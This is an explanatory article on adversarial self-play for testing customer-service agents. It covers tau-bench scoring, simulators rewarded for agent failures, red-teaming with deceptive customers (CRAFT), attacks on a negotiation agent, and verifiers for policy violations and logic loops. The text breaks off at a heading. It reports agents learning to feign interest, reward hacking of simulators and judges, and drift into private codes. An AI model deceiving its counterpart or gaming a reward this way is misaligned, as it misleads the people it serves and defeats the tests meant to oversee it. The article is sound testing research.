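# Adversarial self-play between user simulators and conversational agents as a way to find failures

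## User simulators, conversational agents and self-play

A conversational agent is a program, now usually a large language model with some software around it, that talks with a person and acts on their behalf, for example by looking up an order, changing a booking or issuing a refund. Developers want to find the agent's failures before customers do, but testing with people is slow and expensive, so they often have a second program, called a user simulator, play the customer. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines a user simulator as an agent that mimics how a user interacts with a system. In adversarial self-play, developers reward the simulator when the agent fails, and may also train the agent against it so that both keep learning.

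### A conversation that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an airline to move her flight to a day later. She bought a basic economy ticket some weeks ago, which the airline does not let passengers change. The agent looks up the reservation and refuses, but offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one if she meets the conditions for cancelling. She truthfully replies that she has travel insurance. Before giving a reason for cancelling, she asks about morning departures, bags and which card she can use. The agent finds a flight, quotes the fare and asks her to confirm. She confirms, and mentions in the same message that her meeting has moved. The insurance covers only health and weather, so the agent should refuse again, but it cancels the ticket.

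The conversation is invented, but its rules come from the airline domain of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing customer-service agents. The agent has tools, which are functions it can call to read or change the airline's records, and domain rules, a written document that sets the conditions for changes, refunds and baggage. The cancellation tool does not check the insurance condition, and the rules require the agent to check it before the call. Cancelling the ticket therefore breaks the domain rules, which makes it a policy violation, but the software allows it. The customer did not lie, but she gave the decisive fact only after the agent already had a plan and a "yes".

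Yao and colleagues recorded a real example of a similar failure. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the shop's rules allowed only one exchange call per order. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other. The simulated customer had approved the single exchange without knowing about the limit, as a real customer might.

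### How tau-bench and tau2-bench work

Each tau-bench task contains an instruction for the simulated user and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make, both hidden from the agent. In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. To succeed, the agent must return the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

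The simulator, playing the customer, opens the conversation. At each step the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool, and the simulator receives only the messages. When the simulator writes a stop marker, a program compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's replies for the required information. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The conversation can take any course, so the same task can run many times with different wording.

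An agent can break a rule and still score 1, for example by issuing the right return without asking the customer to confirm. Some tasks also remain unsolvable even after revisions, according to *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of the benchmark.

The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the airline tasks test rule-following more. When Yao and colleagues deleted the domain rules from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the contrast is still useful. An agent can complete most of the retail tasks using common sense, so anyone looking for policy violations will probably learn more from the airline tasks.

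In tau-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, 15 that read the state of a mock phone and 15 that change it. If mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent cannot turn airplane mode off itself. It has to ask the customer to check, then talk them through the fix. A program checks the final state of the phone and the account, for example whether service is connected. The agent's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when it had to work through a customer than when it controlled all the tools itself. The tools also constrain the simulator, because the phone's actual state determines what it can report. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail. Later extensions include *τ-Knowledge*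 (2026), in which the agent must search documents to learn the procedures.

MultiWOZ is an older collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a customer with a goal and another plays the system. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standard datasets. Researchers such as Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio now take the customers' goals from MultiWOZ, have a simulator and an agent hold the conversation, and use a program to check whether the agent completed the task (*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, 2026).

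### Measuring success over repeated trials

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Two measures describe this. Run a task n times and count c successes. Then pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") the probability that all k succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

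pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Researchers compute both for each task and average over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 trials and k = 4. There are five ways to pick four trials. Every pick contains a success, so pass@4 is 1. Just one pick, the one that leaves out the failed trial, contains only successes, so pass^4 is 1/5.

For a customer-service agent, the most important measure is pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, because an airline handles thousands of conversations and each customer gets only one. GPT-4o's average success in tau-bench retail was above 60%, yet its pass^8 was below 25%. The measure is coarse, though. With five trials and k = 4, a single task can only score 1 (no failures), 0.2 (one failure) or 0 (two or more). A simulator that causes one or two extra failures per task can therefore bring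 pass^4 close to zero while the agent still succeeds in most trials.

### Why ordinary simulators miss failures

Most simulators are language models trained as assistants and prompted to play a customer. Sharma and colleagues argue that this training makes them too cooperative and too alike, and Ni and colleagues describe simulated users as "unrealistically cooperative" and overly polite. A good assistant answers the question, gives all the relevant details and stays patient, and the model still does this when it plays a customer. Balog and Zhai add that language models often know more than the average person and give answers that are too perfect, which produces "superusers". These simulated users do not tire or forget what the agent said several messages earlier.

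In the airline example, a cooperative simulator would probably have disclosed everything in its second message: the ticket was basic economy, it was insured, and the customer was cancelling because a meeting had moved. The agent would have refused, and the test would have recorded a success. Repeating the test would not help much, because the simulated customer's wording changes far more between runs than its manner does. So a high pass^k with an ordinary simulator shows only that the agent is reliable with one sort of customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 451 people in the simulator's place and describe the simulated version as an "easy mode".

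Developers can write difficult behaviour into a user simulator's instructions by hand. Some tau-bench instructions do this, such as one that tells the simulator to say only what the agent asks for. But a person has to think of each behaviour beforehand, and the most important failures may be ones nobody anticipated.

### The proposal

Developers can let the simulator search for difficult behaviours instead of listing them themselves. They reward it whenever the agent fails, whether by violating policy or by falling into a logic loop, where the conversation continues but neither the task nor the shared information moves forward. They penalise it when it stops behaving like a customer with a real goal. Developers can use the failures as a test report, or they can train the agent on the conversations where it failed, let the simulator search for weaknesses in the improved agent, and repeat.

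Reinforcement learning is the usual way to do this kind of training. The learner acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more probable. Here an action is a message or a tool call, and a rollout is one complete simulated conversation. The reward typically arrives only at the end, so the procedure runs many rollouts, compares their scores and shifts the model towards what it did in the better ones. Usually only the agent learns, and it practises with a frozen simulator, which does not change during training. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator for this purpose, trained on what people wrote to assistants and, for some conversations, on the reasons they gave for writing it. The simulator is meant to be realistic and is not rewarded when the agent fails.

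The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and an agent can learn to raise it in ways that defeat its purpose. This is called reward hacking, and it happens even with a friendly simulator. In an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), one agent trained with a simulator that sampled its words at a low temperature, meaning with little randomness, and another trained with a simulator at a higher temperature. The first agent earned higher rewards and earned them sooner, but the second held up better with a simulator built on a different language model. The first had partly learned the quirks of its own simulator, which doesn't help customers.

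Self-play is training in which a model improves by interacting with a copy of itself or with another model that is also learning. Chess and Go programs became very strong this way because their opponents improved along with them. Dialogue research has used the term more loosely. In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018), a user simulator and a system bot cooperate to produce outlines of conversations, which crowd workers reword into natural language as training data. Adversarial self-play is closer to chess, because the simulator is rewarded when the agent fails. But conversation, unlike chess, has no rules that fix which moves are legal and who has won, so developers must supply a verifier that decides whether the agent failed and a test of whether the simulated user behaved fairly. If either has a gap, the simulator can earn rewards by exploiting it without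 finding a real weakness in the agent.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to stating the whole idea. Their system, StressSim, gives the simulator a score of −s − β(1 − C), where s is the share of the required sub-tasks that the agent completed and C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. In a valid conversation, the simulated user pursues the assigned goal, supplies the information the agent needs and behaves as a person might. With β set to 5, valid conversations score between −1 and 0 and invalid ones between −6 and −5, so a valid conversation in which the agent completed every sub-task still scores higher than an invalid one in which it completed none. StressSim implements only the simulator's half of the proposal, since the agent never changes. It also keeps the simulator's underlying model fixed and searches for better instructions for the part that plans each turn.

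The surveys cover parts of adversarial self-play. Balog and Zhai suggest configuring a simulator as an adversarial user, for example one that tries to induce system errors, to expose edge cases at scale. They do not propose rewarding it for success or retraining the agent in turn. Their general account instead rewards the simulator for mimicking real users and the agent for completing the task. Rewarding the simulator for the agent's failures would replace the goal of mimicking real users, so realism would have to be added back as a constraint. Ni and colleagues cover reinforcement learning for simulators, but the rewards in their main discussion serve aims such as personalisation, memory and clarifying what the user wants, and none is for making the agent fail.

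*Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (2025) presents VisionForge, an earlier system that finds and repairs faults in a rough way, without any training. One chatbot plays a possible user and talks to the developer's chatbot until some unwanted behaviour appears. The system then edits the prompt of the developer's chatbot. The simulated user only samples different parts of the conversation space and is not rewarded for finding faults.

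### What "adversarial" means

Researchers use "adversarial" for simulators with quite different aims. In StressSim, the aim is to make the agent fail at a legitimate request. The customer may be hard to deal with, but she pursues the goal in her instructions, and a competent agent could help her achieve it.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a user simulator trained against a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. The developers keep retraining the discriminator as the simulator improves, because a discriminator trained only once can leave the simulator easier to spot. This adversarial training makes the simulated customer more natural, but the simulator's reward does not depend on whether the agent succeeds.

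Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, point out that tau-bench assumes a user without a strategy, while some real customers try to get around the rules for personal gain. Their system, CRAFT, reads the domain rules, plans a deception and lists the facts to withhold. In the airline example, a hostile customer would say she is ill or that the airline cancelled the flight, and would never mention the meeting.

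Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action. If the agent garbles a tool call and nothing happens, it may have failed its task, but the attack has failed too. They also report pass@k, with c as the number of successful attacks, so a higher score means the agent is more vulnerable.

In practice, a difficult customer is hard to distinguish from a hostile one. StressSim's planner may have the simulated user make mistakes, and a customer who wrongly remembers buying insurance types the same sentence as one who lies about it. A tester cannot tell them apart from the transcript alone and has to know which facts and goals were in the simulator's instructions.

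## Earlier experiments with dialogue agents trained against each other

Self-play had its great successes in zero-sum games such as Go, chess and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Liao, Tomlin and Klein note in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that self-play provably leads to optimal play in some two-player zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computing power. Optimal play also works against unfamiliar opponents, because a strategy that secures a draw against the best possible opponent secures at least a draw against any other. A Go program can therefore practise only against itself and still beat people. Researchers who applied self-play to dialogue had no such guarantee, because a conversation partner has to understand the message and often has to agree to something.

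### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pile. Some items are worth something to both players, so they cannot both score 10. They negotiate in writing, and then each separately records the split they think they agreed on. Both score 0 if the records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

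Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 games between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to train a copy against the original, rewarding the copy for the points it scored. They kept the original frozen because the models diverged from human language when both were updated. Even then, they added a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. The agent also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the best average result.

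Against the imitation model, the agent with both improvements averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2, and 94% of games ended in a deal. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, and only 57% of games ended in a deal. The plain imitation model had averaged 4.7 against people, so the improvements did not raise the average score with them. The improved agent's deals were worth more to it (8.0 points, compared with 6.2), but people walked away more often. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the agent rephrasing the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation model, whereas people often preferred zero points to giving in.

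The agent also learned to feign interest in things it did not want. In one game, only the two hats had any value for it. It first offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, it conceded the books and took the hats, scoring the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this but do not report how often they occurred. The people in the training data were mostly honest, and nobody had programmed the tactic.

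### Attacking the negotiation agent and retraining it

Of the early experiments, the one in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems* (Cheng, Wei and Hsieh, 2019) came closest to the full adversarial proposal. The researchers targeted the agent of Lewis and colleagues and built attackers whose reward was their own score minus the target's. They also changed the rules in the attackers' favour by making the attacker's record of the split always match the target's, so every game counted as a deal. In the original game, both players can lose all their points if the target misunderstands the deal.

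In the black-box attacks, the attacker saw only the target's messages and final decision. One attacker was trained with reinforcement learning. In another attack, called the transfer attack, the attacker played normally for three turns and then sent the kind of sentence that had worked in other games.

In the white-box attacks, the attacker can read the target's network. The attacker drafts an ordinary message, then replaces two words with whichever ones push the target furthest towards a bad decision. In the reactive attack, it looks for wording that makes the target end the conversation at once and record a poor split. In the preemptive attack, it tries to make the target lower its demand in the next reply, then ends the conversation. The strongest attacker tries both attacks at every turn and sends an ordinary message when neither works.

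For the retraining, Cheng and colleagues wrote the problem as

min over θ_agent of max over θ_attacker of (S_attacker − S_agent),

where θ stands for a network's adjustable weights and S for its score. They updated the agent, then updated the attacker to counter it, and repeated this until the process settled. They alternated because an agent trained on the output of a single attack tends to overfit to that attack. Only the reinforcement-learning attacker took part in the training, so the other attacks tested whether the resistance carried over. The table gives the opponent's average lead over the agent in 2,000 random games.

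| Opponent | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiator | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| Transfer attack | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Reinforcement-learning attack | +2.32 | −1.80 |
| Preemptive attack | +0.77 | −1.77 |
| Reactive attack | +4.95 | +4.52 |
| Strongest combined attack | +5.78 | +3.98 |

The agent learned to resist the attacker it had trained with and the preemptive attack, but the reactive attack still worked almost as well as before. The averages also make the retraining look slightly more effective than it was, since the reinforcement-learning attacker still outscored the agent in 63% of games, down from 69%. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they trained this attacker afresh against the finished agent, which would have been a harder test. The agent did improve with the ordinary negotiator, reaching deals in 92% of games, up from 76%, and raising its own score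 from 5.00 to 6.64.

The example dialogues suggest that the attacks worked more because the agent misread messages than because it bargained badly. In one, the agent had asked for the ball and the hats. The attacker wrote "take book you get rest", and the agent answered "deal" and recorded only the book, worth 2 points. In another, the attacker wrote "i need the balls and fine book", and the agent ended the conversation and claimed nothing of value. Real people would rarely type such sentences, and those who did would not have the attacker's guarantee that the two records match.

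After retraining, sentences that ended the conversation quickly were much harder to find. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to detect slightly unnatural wording, which would help against this attacker but probably less against a fluent one. All the tests were between agents, so they do not show whether people would have found the retrained agent better or worse. Cheng and colleagues also do not report a measure of its language after retraining, although both sides were now learning, an approach Lewis and colleagues had given up on.

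### Language drift

Researchers call it language drift when a model's messages gradually depart from human language because its training rewards only success at the task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied it with two translation models in a chain. The first translates a sentence into an intermediate language, and the second translates the result into the target language. If the reward depends only on the final translation, nothing keeps the intermediate text readable.

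Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured how much drift lowers a model's success when people replace its training partner. A speaker model describes one of two pictures, a listener model has to pick the right one, and both earn a reward if it does. A speaker that learned from scratch together with its listener succeeded 98% of the time on difficult pairs, but with human listeners it succeeded 50% of the time, which is chance level.

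Starting from human language helped but did not solve the problem. A speaker that learned to write captions from human examples and was then trained for the reward scored 82% with its partner but 62% with people. Before the reward training, people had understood its captions 78% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities raised the score with people to 69%. The best method, which scored 86% with people, left the caption writer unchanged and used the reward only to learn which of 20 candidate captions to send.

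Bad grammar is the easiest kind of drift to notice. Words can also change their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. The hardest kind to detect is what Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift, in which the message is correct English but has gained an extra meaning between the two models. To isolate it, they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. Every message was therefore fluent and true, so a check on either would not have caught the drift. As they allowed the reward to adjust more parts of the two networks, success with the partner rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still chose correctly, perhaps because the pair had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat or a darker image.

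One remedy is to keep the partner fixed and tie it to human language. A listener trained on human captions and then frozen predicted fairly well how people would do, and speakers trained with it generally lost less clarity. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) suggested another remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They copy the model, train the copy on the task for a while, train the original to imitate the copy's messages, and repeat. This reduced drift and improved task success in their two test games.

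### Cooperative self-play and "opposite day"

The cooperative method in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* avoids drift because neither program learns. The simulator works through a list of goals, and the system bot follows fixed rules. They exchange abstract moves, such as "inform, date = tomorrow". Crowd workers reword these as natural sentences, and two other workers check that each sentence kept its meaning. This produced 3,000 conversations about restaurants and cinema tickets. But a simulator of this kind can produce only the behaviour its engineers gave it. The developers accepted this limit because they wanted reliable coverage of the most important interactions first, and planned for the agent to learn from real users later. Language models can now write the sentences instead of crowd workers, which removes most of the cost but also removes the human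 check.

In *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (2021), Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues trained both agents from scratch on a task small enough to solve completely. A passenger wants to go to Starbucks or Peet's and names one of them. The driver hears only the name and drives to one of them. Both get −1 for the wrong place and +1 for the right one, with an extra 0.1 if the passenger named it truthfully.

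Most runs ended with an honest passenger and an obedient driver. In 3 of 100 runs with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 16 of 100 with PPO, a more elaborate one, the pair settled on what the researchers call "opposite day". The passenger says Peet's when she wants Starbucks, and the driver goes to Starbucks. They always arrive at the right place and miss only the 0.1 bonus. A real passenger would name the café she wanted, so this driver would always take her to the wrong one.

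Opposite day persists because neither side can improve by changing alone. If the passenger starts telling the truth while the driver still does the reverse, both lose. Game theorists call a pair of strategies with this property an equilibrium. This tiny game has seven, including one in which the passenger always says Starbucks and the driver always goes there. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues computed them all in under a second and picked the one with the highest reward, while the learning algorithms took more than a minute on average. The calculation avoids bad conventions, but it requires a complete tree of possible moves, which would be enormous for a realistic conversation.

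### Why winning and communicating come apart

Unlike a capture in Go, a sentence affects the outcome only through the listener's interpretation of it, so two models can earn the reward with any code they share. The training score then measures how well the pair works together, not how well either model would communicate with people, who don't know the code. Without the bonus for truthfulness, models that consistently said the opposite of what they meant would have scored exactly as well as honest ones.

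Agents trained against each other can do badly with people even without developing private codes. The agent of Lewis and colleagues wrote understandable English and still did badly with people. Its training partner lacked people's readiness to walk away from a stubborn negotiator, so the agent never learned to avoid annoying people. An attacker rewarded for the other side's losses does not even need to be understood, as the "fine book" example showed, because it gains from any string of words that the target misreads. An agent's high success rate against a simulator, or a simulator's against an agent, therefore cannot replace a test with people.

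### The same game with large language models

The experiments up to 2021 used small networks, many of which had little or no knowledge of language beyond the task. Liao and colleagues repeated Deal or No Deal with the large language model GPT-3.5, which already wrote good English, and varied how far the players' interests conflicted. Each player's reward was X + λY, where X is the player's own points and Y is the partner's. Setting λ = 0 gives the original, semi-competitive game. With λ = 1 both players are rewarded for their combined points, and with λ = −1 each gains exactly what the other loses. Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations with above-average scores. They repeated this process up to ten times.

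Sixty crowd workers then played against models from different stages of the cooperative and semi-competitive training, in 1,175 conversations. Average scores rose both in self-play and in games with people.

| Version | Self-play, before → after | With people, before → best |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (maximum 10) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

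These results challenge the earlier belief that models need human examples of the task to avoid drifting into a private language. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that stronger language models are less prone to the problem. A model trained on text from many people may also behave less like a single partner and more like many different ones.

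Most of the model's improvement came from following the rules and finishing the game, not from negotiating much better. Before training, it completed a valid deal with itself in only 7% of games, and it often failed because it invented items or forgot its own values. After training, it completed a valid deal in 96% of semi-competitive games with itself and 77% of those with people. When the researchers excluded failed games, further rounds of training were no longer associated with higher scores against people.

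Self-play also did not keep improving a model that Liao and colleagues had first trained on example games written by GPT-4. Its semi-competitive score with people peaked at 5.8 after two rounds and fell to 3.6 after the third. The self-play score barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

The effect on diversity depended on the reward. Conversations became shorter and the vocabulary shrank in the semi-competitive game, while in the cooperative game conversations became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, probably because partners with a shared goal gain by telling each other everything. The semi-competitive model still did well with people, but the same loss of diversity would be more serious in a user simulator, because the tests would cover fewer kinds of customer.

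Liao and colleagues also found that dishonesty fell after self-play training, whereas Lewis and colleagues had found that it rose. In the semi-competitive game, the share of messages that misstated the player's values, offered impossible splits or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. This measure counts plain mistakes as well as lies, and the untrained model made many mistakes. It might also miss feigned interest, because a player can ask for worthless books without stating what they are worth. The finding weakens the idea that self-play always teaches deception, but it does not directly contradict the 2017 examples.

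The strictly competitive version, which is the closest to adversarial self-play between a simulator and an agent, failed. The model reached more and more deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of its preliminary games with people ended without a deal. It wrote fluent English but had learned to record the items its opponent should get instead of its own share. When both copies do this, their records still add up to the whole pile, so the game counts as a deal. But a person records her own share, so she and the model claim the same items and both score zero. Liao and colleagues explain that few strictly competitive games ended in a valid deal, so the model had little to learn from and training reinforced a mistake that happened to work.

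### Strict competition in later work

A later study, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trained language models on a strictly competitive word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender unknowingly say a secret word. The models first imitated GPT-4's games and then practised against themselves, after which they scored higher on most reasoning tests. To protect the models' general language ability, the researchers mixed in ordinary training text and penalised large changes to the models. Both players learned to win with less communication. The researchers warn that they did not examine whether the models had also learned to cheat or bluff.

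In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, all zero-sum. One small model's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits, so freezing the partner, the early remedy for drift, has a drawback. In self-play, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps unless the researchers compared each reward with the usual result for that role in that game. The gains were in mathematics, general knowledge and other games, so they are weak evidence of whether a customer would understand the model or get what she asked for.

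*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary conversation. A single model plays every participant in social scenes, such as a buyer and a seller with opposing aims, and learns from each participant's outcome. After training, the model sought compromise more often than before, unlike the stubborn negotiator of 2017. The researchers also ran into reward hacking and had to filter out low-quality turns. They used versions of GPT-5 both to give the rewards and to judge the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce conversations that GPT-5 rates highly.

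## What counts as a failure and how it is detected

A simulator rewarded for failures will learn to produce any conversations that the verifier wrongly marks as failures, and it gets no reward for finding kinds of failure that the verifier overlooks.

### Five kinds of failure

| Kind | Airline example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The agent cancels a ticket that the rules do not let it cancel | Tool calls and usually the final database |
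| Wrong final record | The agent books the right flight on the wrong day | Final database |
| False statement about the rules | The agent tells a customer that her insurance covers any reason for cancelling | Messages only |
| Logic loop | The agent keeps asking for a payment method that the customer has already named | Sequence of messages and tool calls |
| Abandoned task | The agent transfers a customer to a human when it could have added her bag itself | Final database if a change was due, otherwise messages |

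A single mistake can count as two kinds of failure. The agent that cancelled the basic economy ticket because of a moved meeting took a forbidden action and left a wrong record. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides false statements further, separating misstatements of the rules from claims to have done something the agent never did and from invented data such as prices and confirmation numbers.

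Abandonment is easy to count when the agent has to declare that it has finished. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tested nine agents on 2,620 dialogues each, the share of these declarations in which the agent gave up ranged from 0.1% to 12.4%. Agents that gave up more often tended to complete fewer tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But giving up is sometimes correct, because the rules may forbid what the customer wants. Sometimes neither side ends the conversation, and the software stops it at a limit. This happened in nearly half of one set of failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), so a verifier should record such endings separately.

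### Comparing the final database

Tau-bench's database comparison takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and does not depend on what the agent claims to have done. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this last property as a reason to trust the database over the transcript, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

Checking the final database also catches many forbidden actions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that blocks tool calls that break the written rules. In the airline domain, a forbidden call usually corrupts the final database, so the task already counts as failed. Blocking these calls made the agent more consistent, raising the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1 from 0.51 to 0.67. In retail, blocking made no significant difference.

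This check misses failures that don't change the records. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that the agent's statements, apart from any phrases the task requires, and its transfers to a human "leave no trace" in the grading. Cao and colleagues used a model to re-examine tau-bench conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% contained at least one violation, depending on the agent's model and the domain. Not all of these were policy violations, because the criteria also covered ignored preferences and unanswered questions. Under this stricter standard, GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%.

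*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checked runs of a later version of the benchmark for policy violations only. It found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by one small model and in 151 of 163 runs by another. A reward based on the database alone would do little to steer a simulator toward most of these failures.

### Checking tool calls against coded rules

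A program can also read the log of tool calls and test each one against the domain rules. The airline's cancellation rule, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) sets it out, is:

cancellation allowed = booked within the last 24 hours, OR the airline cancelled the flight, OR business class, OR the insurance covers the reason

The program can check the first three conditions against the airline's records. The fourth depends on what the customer said, so the program would have to find her mention of the moved meeting in the conversation and recognise it as her reason for cancelling.

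Many rules have this problem. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts 43 requirements in the airline rules and 28 in the retail rules. From the details of a single call, a program can check only 14 of the airline requirements and none of the retail ones. About half of the retail requirements depend on whether the agent looked something up first, which is in the log, and the rest depend at least partly on the dialogue.

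Translating the rules into code can also introduce errors. In PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 turned the airline rules into a checklist, which the researchers compared with the original. The checklist gave certain premium customers three free bags instead of four. A simulator rewarded for making the agent violate this checklist could ask for the fourth bag, and the checklist would count the agent's correct approval as a failure.

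### Asking a judge model

A verifier has to understand free text to find a false statement in it, so developers usually use another language model for this. In Cao and colleagues' study, the judge model, GPT-5, received the rules, the correct outcome and the whole transcript, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred. The researchers then read all 131 airline conversations that the benchmark had passed and the judge had flagged, and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. This figure measures how often the judge's flags were correct, not how many violations it missed. Some of the incorrect flags came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" where the rules used "non-refundable".

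Zhang and colleagues found a less reliable judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks. Given identical input twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks, even with random sampling turned off. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numerical errors of up to 5%, yet it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40.

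Judges are also poor at detecting when an agent is unpleasant to deal with. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) used a single model to write test conversations and to judge them, and each score helped set the difficulty of the next test. Five of the ten people who tested the same travel planner as the automated system complained about its tone, which the system did not detect. A search guided by a judge's scores will tend to miss any problem the judge misses.

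Barres and colleagues included judge-model checks in τ²-bench, along with checks of the database, the required information and the agent's actions. However, the judge model's verdict doesn't count towards the score in any of the airline and banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Defining and detecting a logic loop

Loops need a definition that a program can apply. Call one agent message and the customer's reply an exchange. Let D_t be the task state after exchange t, meaning the database and anything else the tools can change. Let I_t be the relevant facts that the two sides have told each other by then. A logic loop has occurred at exchange t if the customer's goal is still open and

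D_{t−k} = … = D_t and I_{t−k} = … = I_t,

that is, if the last k exchanges changed neither.

Suppose a customer wants to add a bag to her booking. The agent asks for her booking reference, and she gives it. It then asks how she will pay, and she says with the card on her profile. Her profile holds two cards, but the agent does not mention this. It asks her to confirm the payment method, and she gives the same answer. It thanks her and asks which card she wants to use, and she says the one on file. It apologises for the confusion and asks her to specify a card, and she repeats her answer.

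The first two exchanges each added a fact, and the next three added nothing, so with k = 3 the program reports a loop after the fifth exchange. If the agent had listed the two cards in the fourth exchange, the shared information would have grown and the count would have restarted.

A smaller k finds loops sooner but gives more false alarms, for example when a customer needs a moment to find her card. The simulated user in *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) may leave after two consecutive turns without new information. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, waits until the same action has returned the same result four times in a row, according to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

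The goal also has to be open. An agent that has correctly refused a refund and explained why has finished its task, even if the customer keeps asking. Without this condition, a simulator could earn its reward by repeating a forbidden request until the counter reached k. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) calls a similar stalemate a "compliance deadlock", in which one side won't proceed unless the agent does something it isn't allowed to do.

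Comparing text will not catch the payment loop, because the agent words its question differently each time. *Constitutional Gating* calls such exchanges "polite loops". Detecting them requires either a list of the facts each task needs, which a program can check off, or a judge model that decides whether a message added anything. Repeated tool calls are much easier to find. Chen and colleagues look for an identical call that returns an identical result. *TIDE* (2026) instead tracks the task state and reports a loop when the agent returns to an earlier state and then immediately repeats the same cycle. That would catch an agent that keeps switching a booking between two flights, which the definition above misses because the database keeps changing.

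### How often agents get stuck

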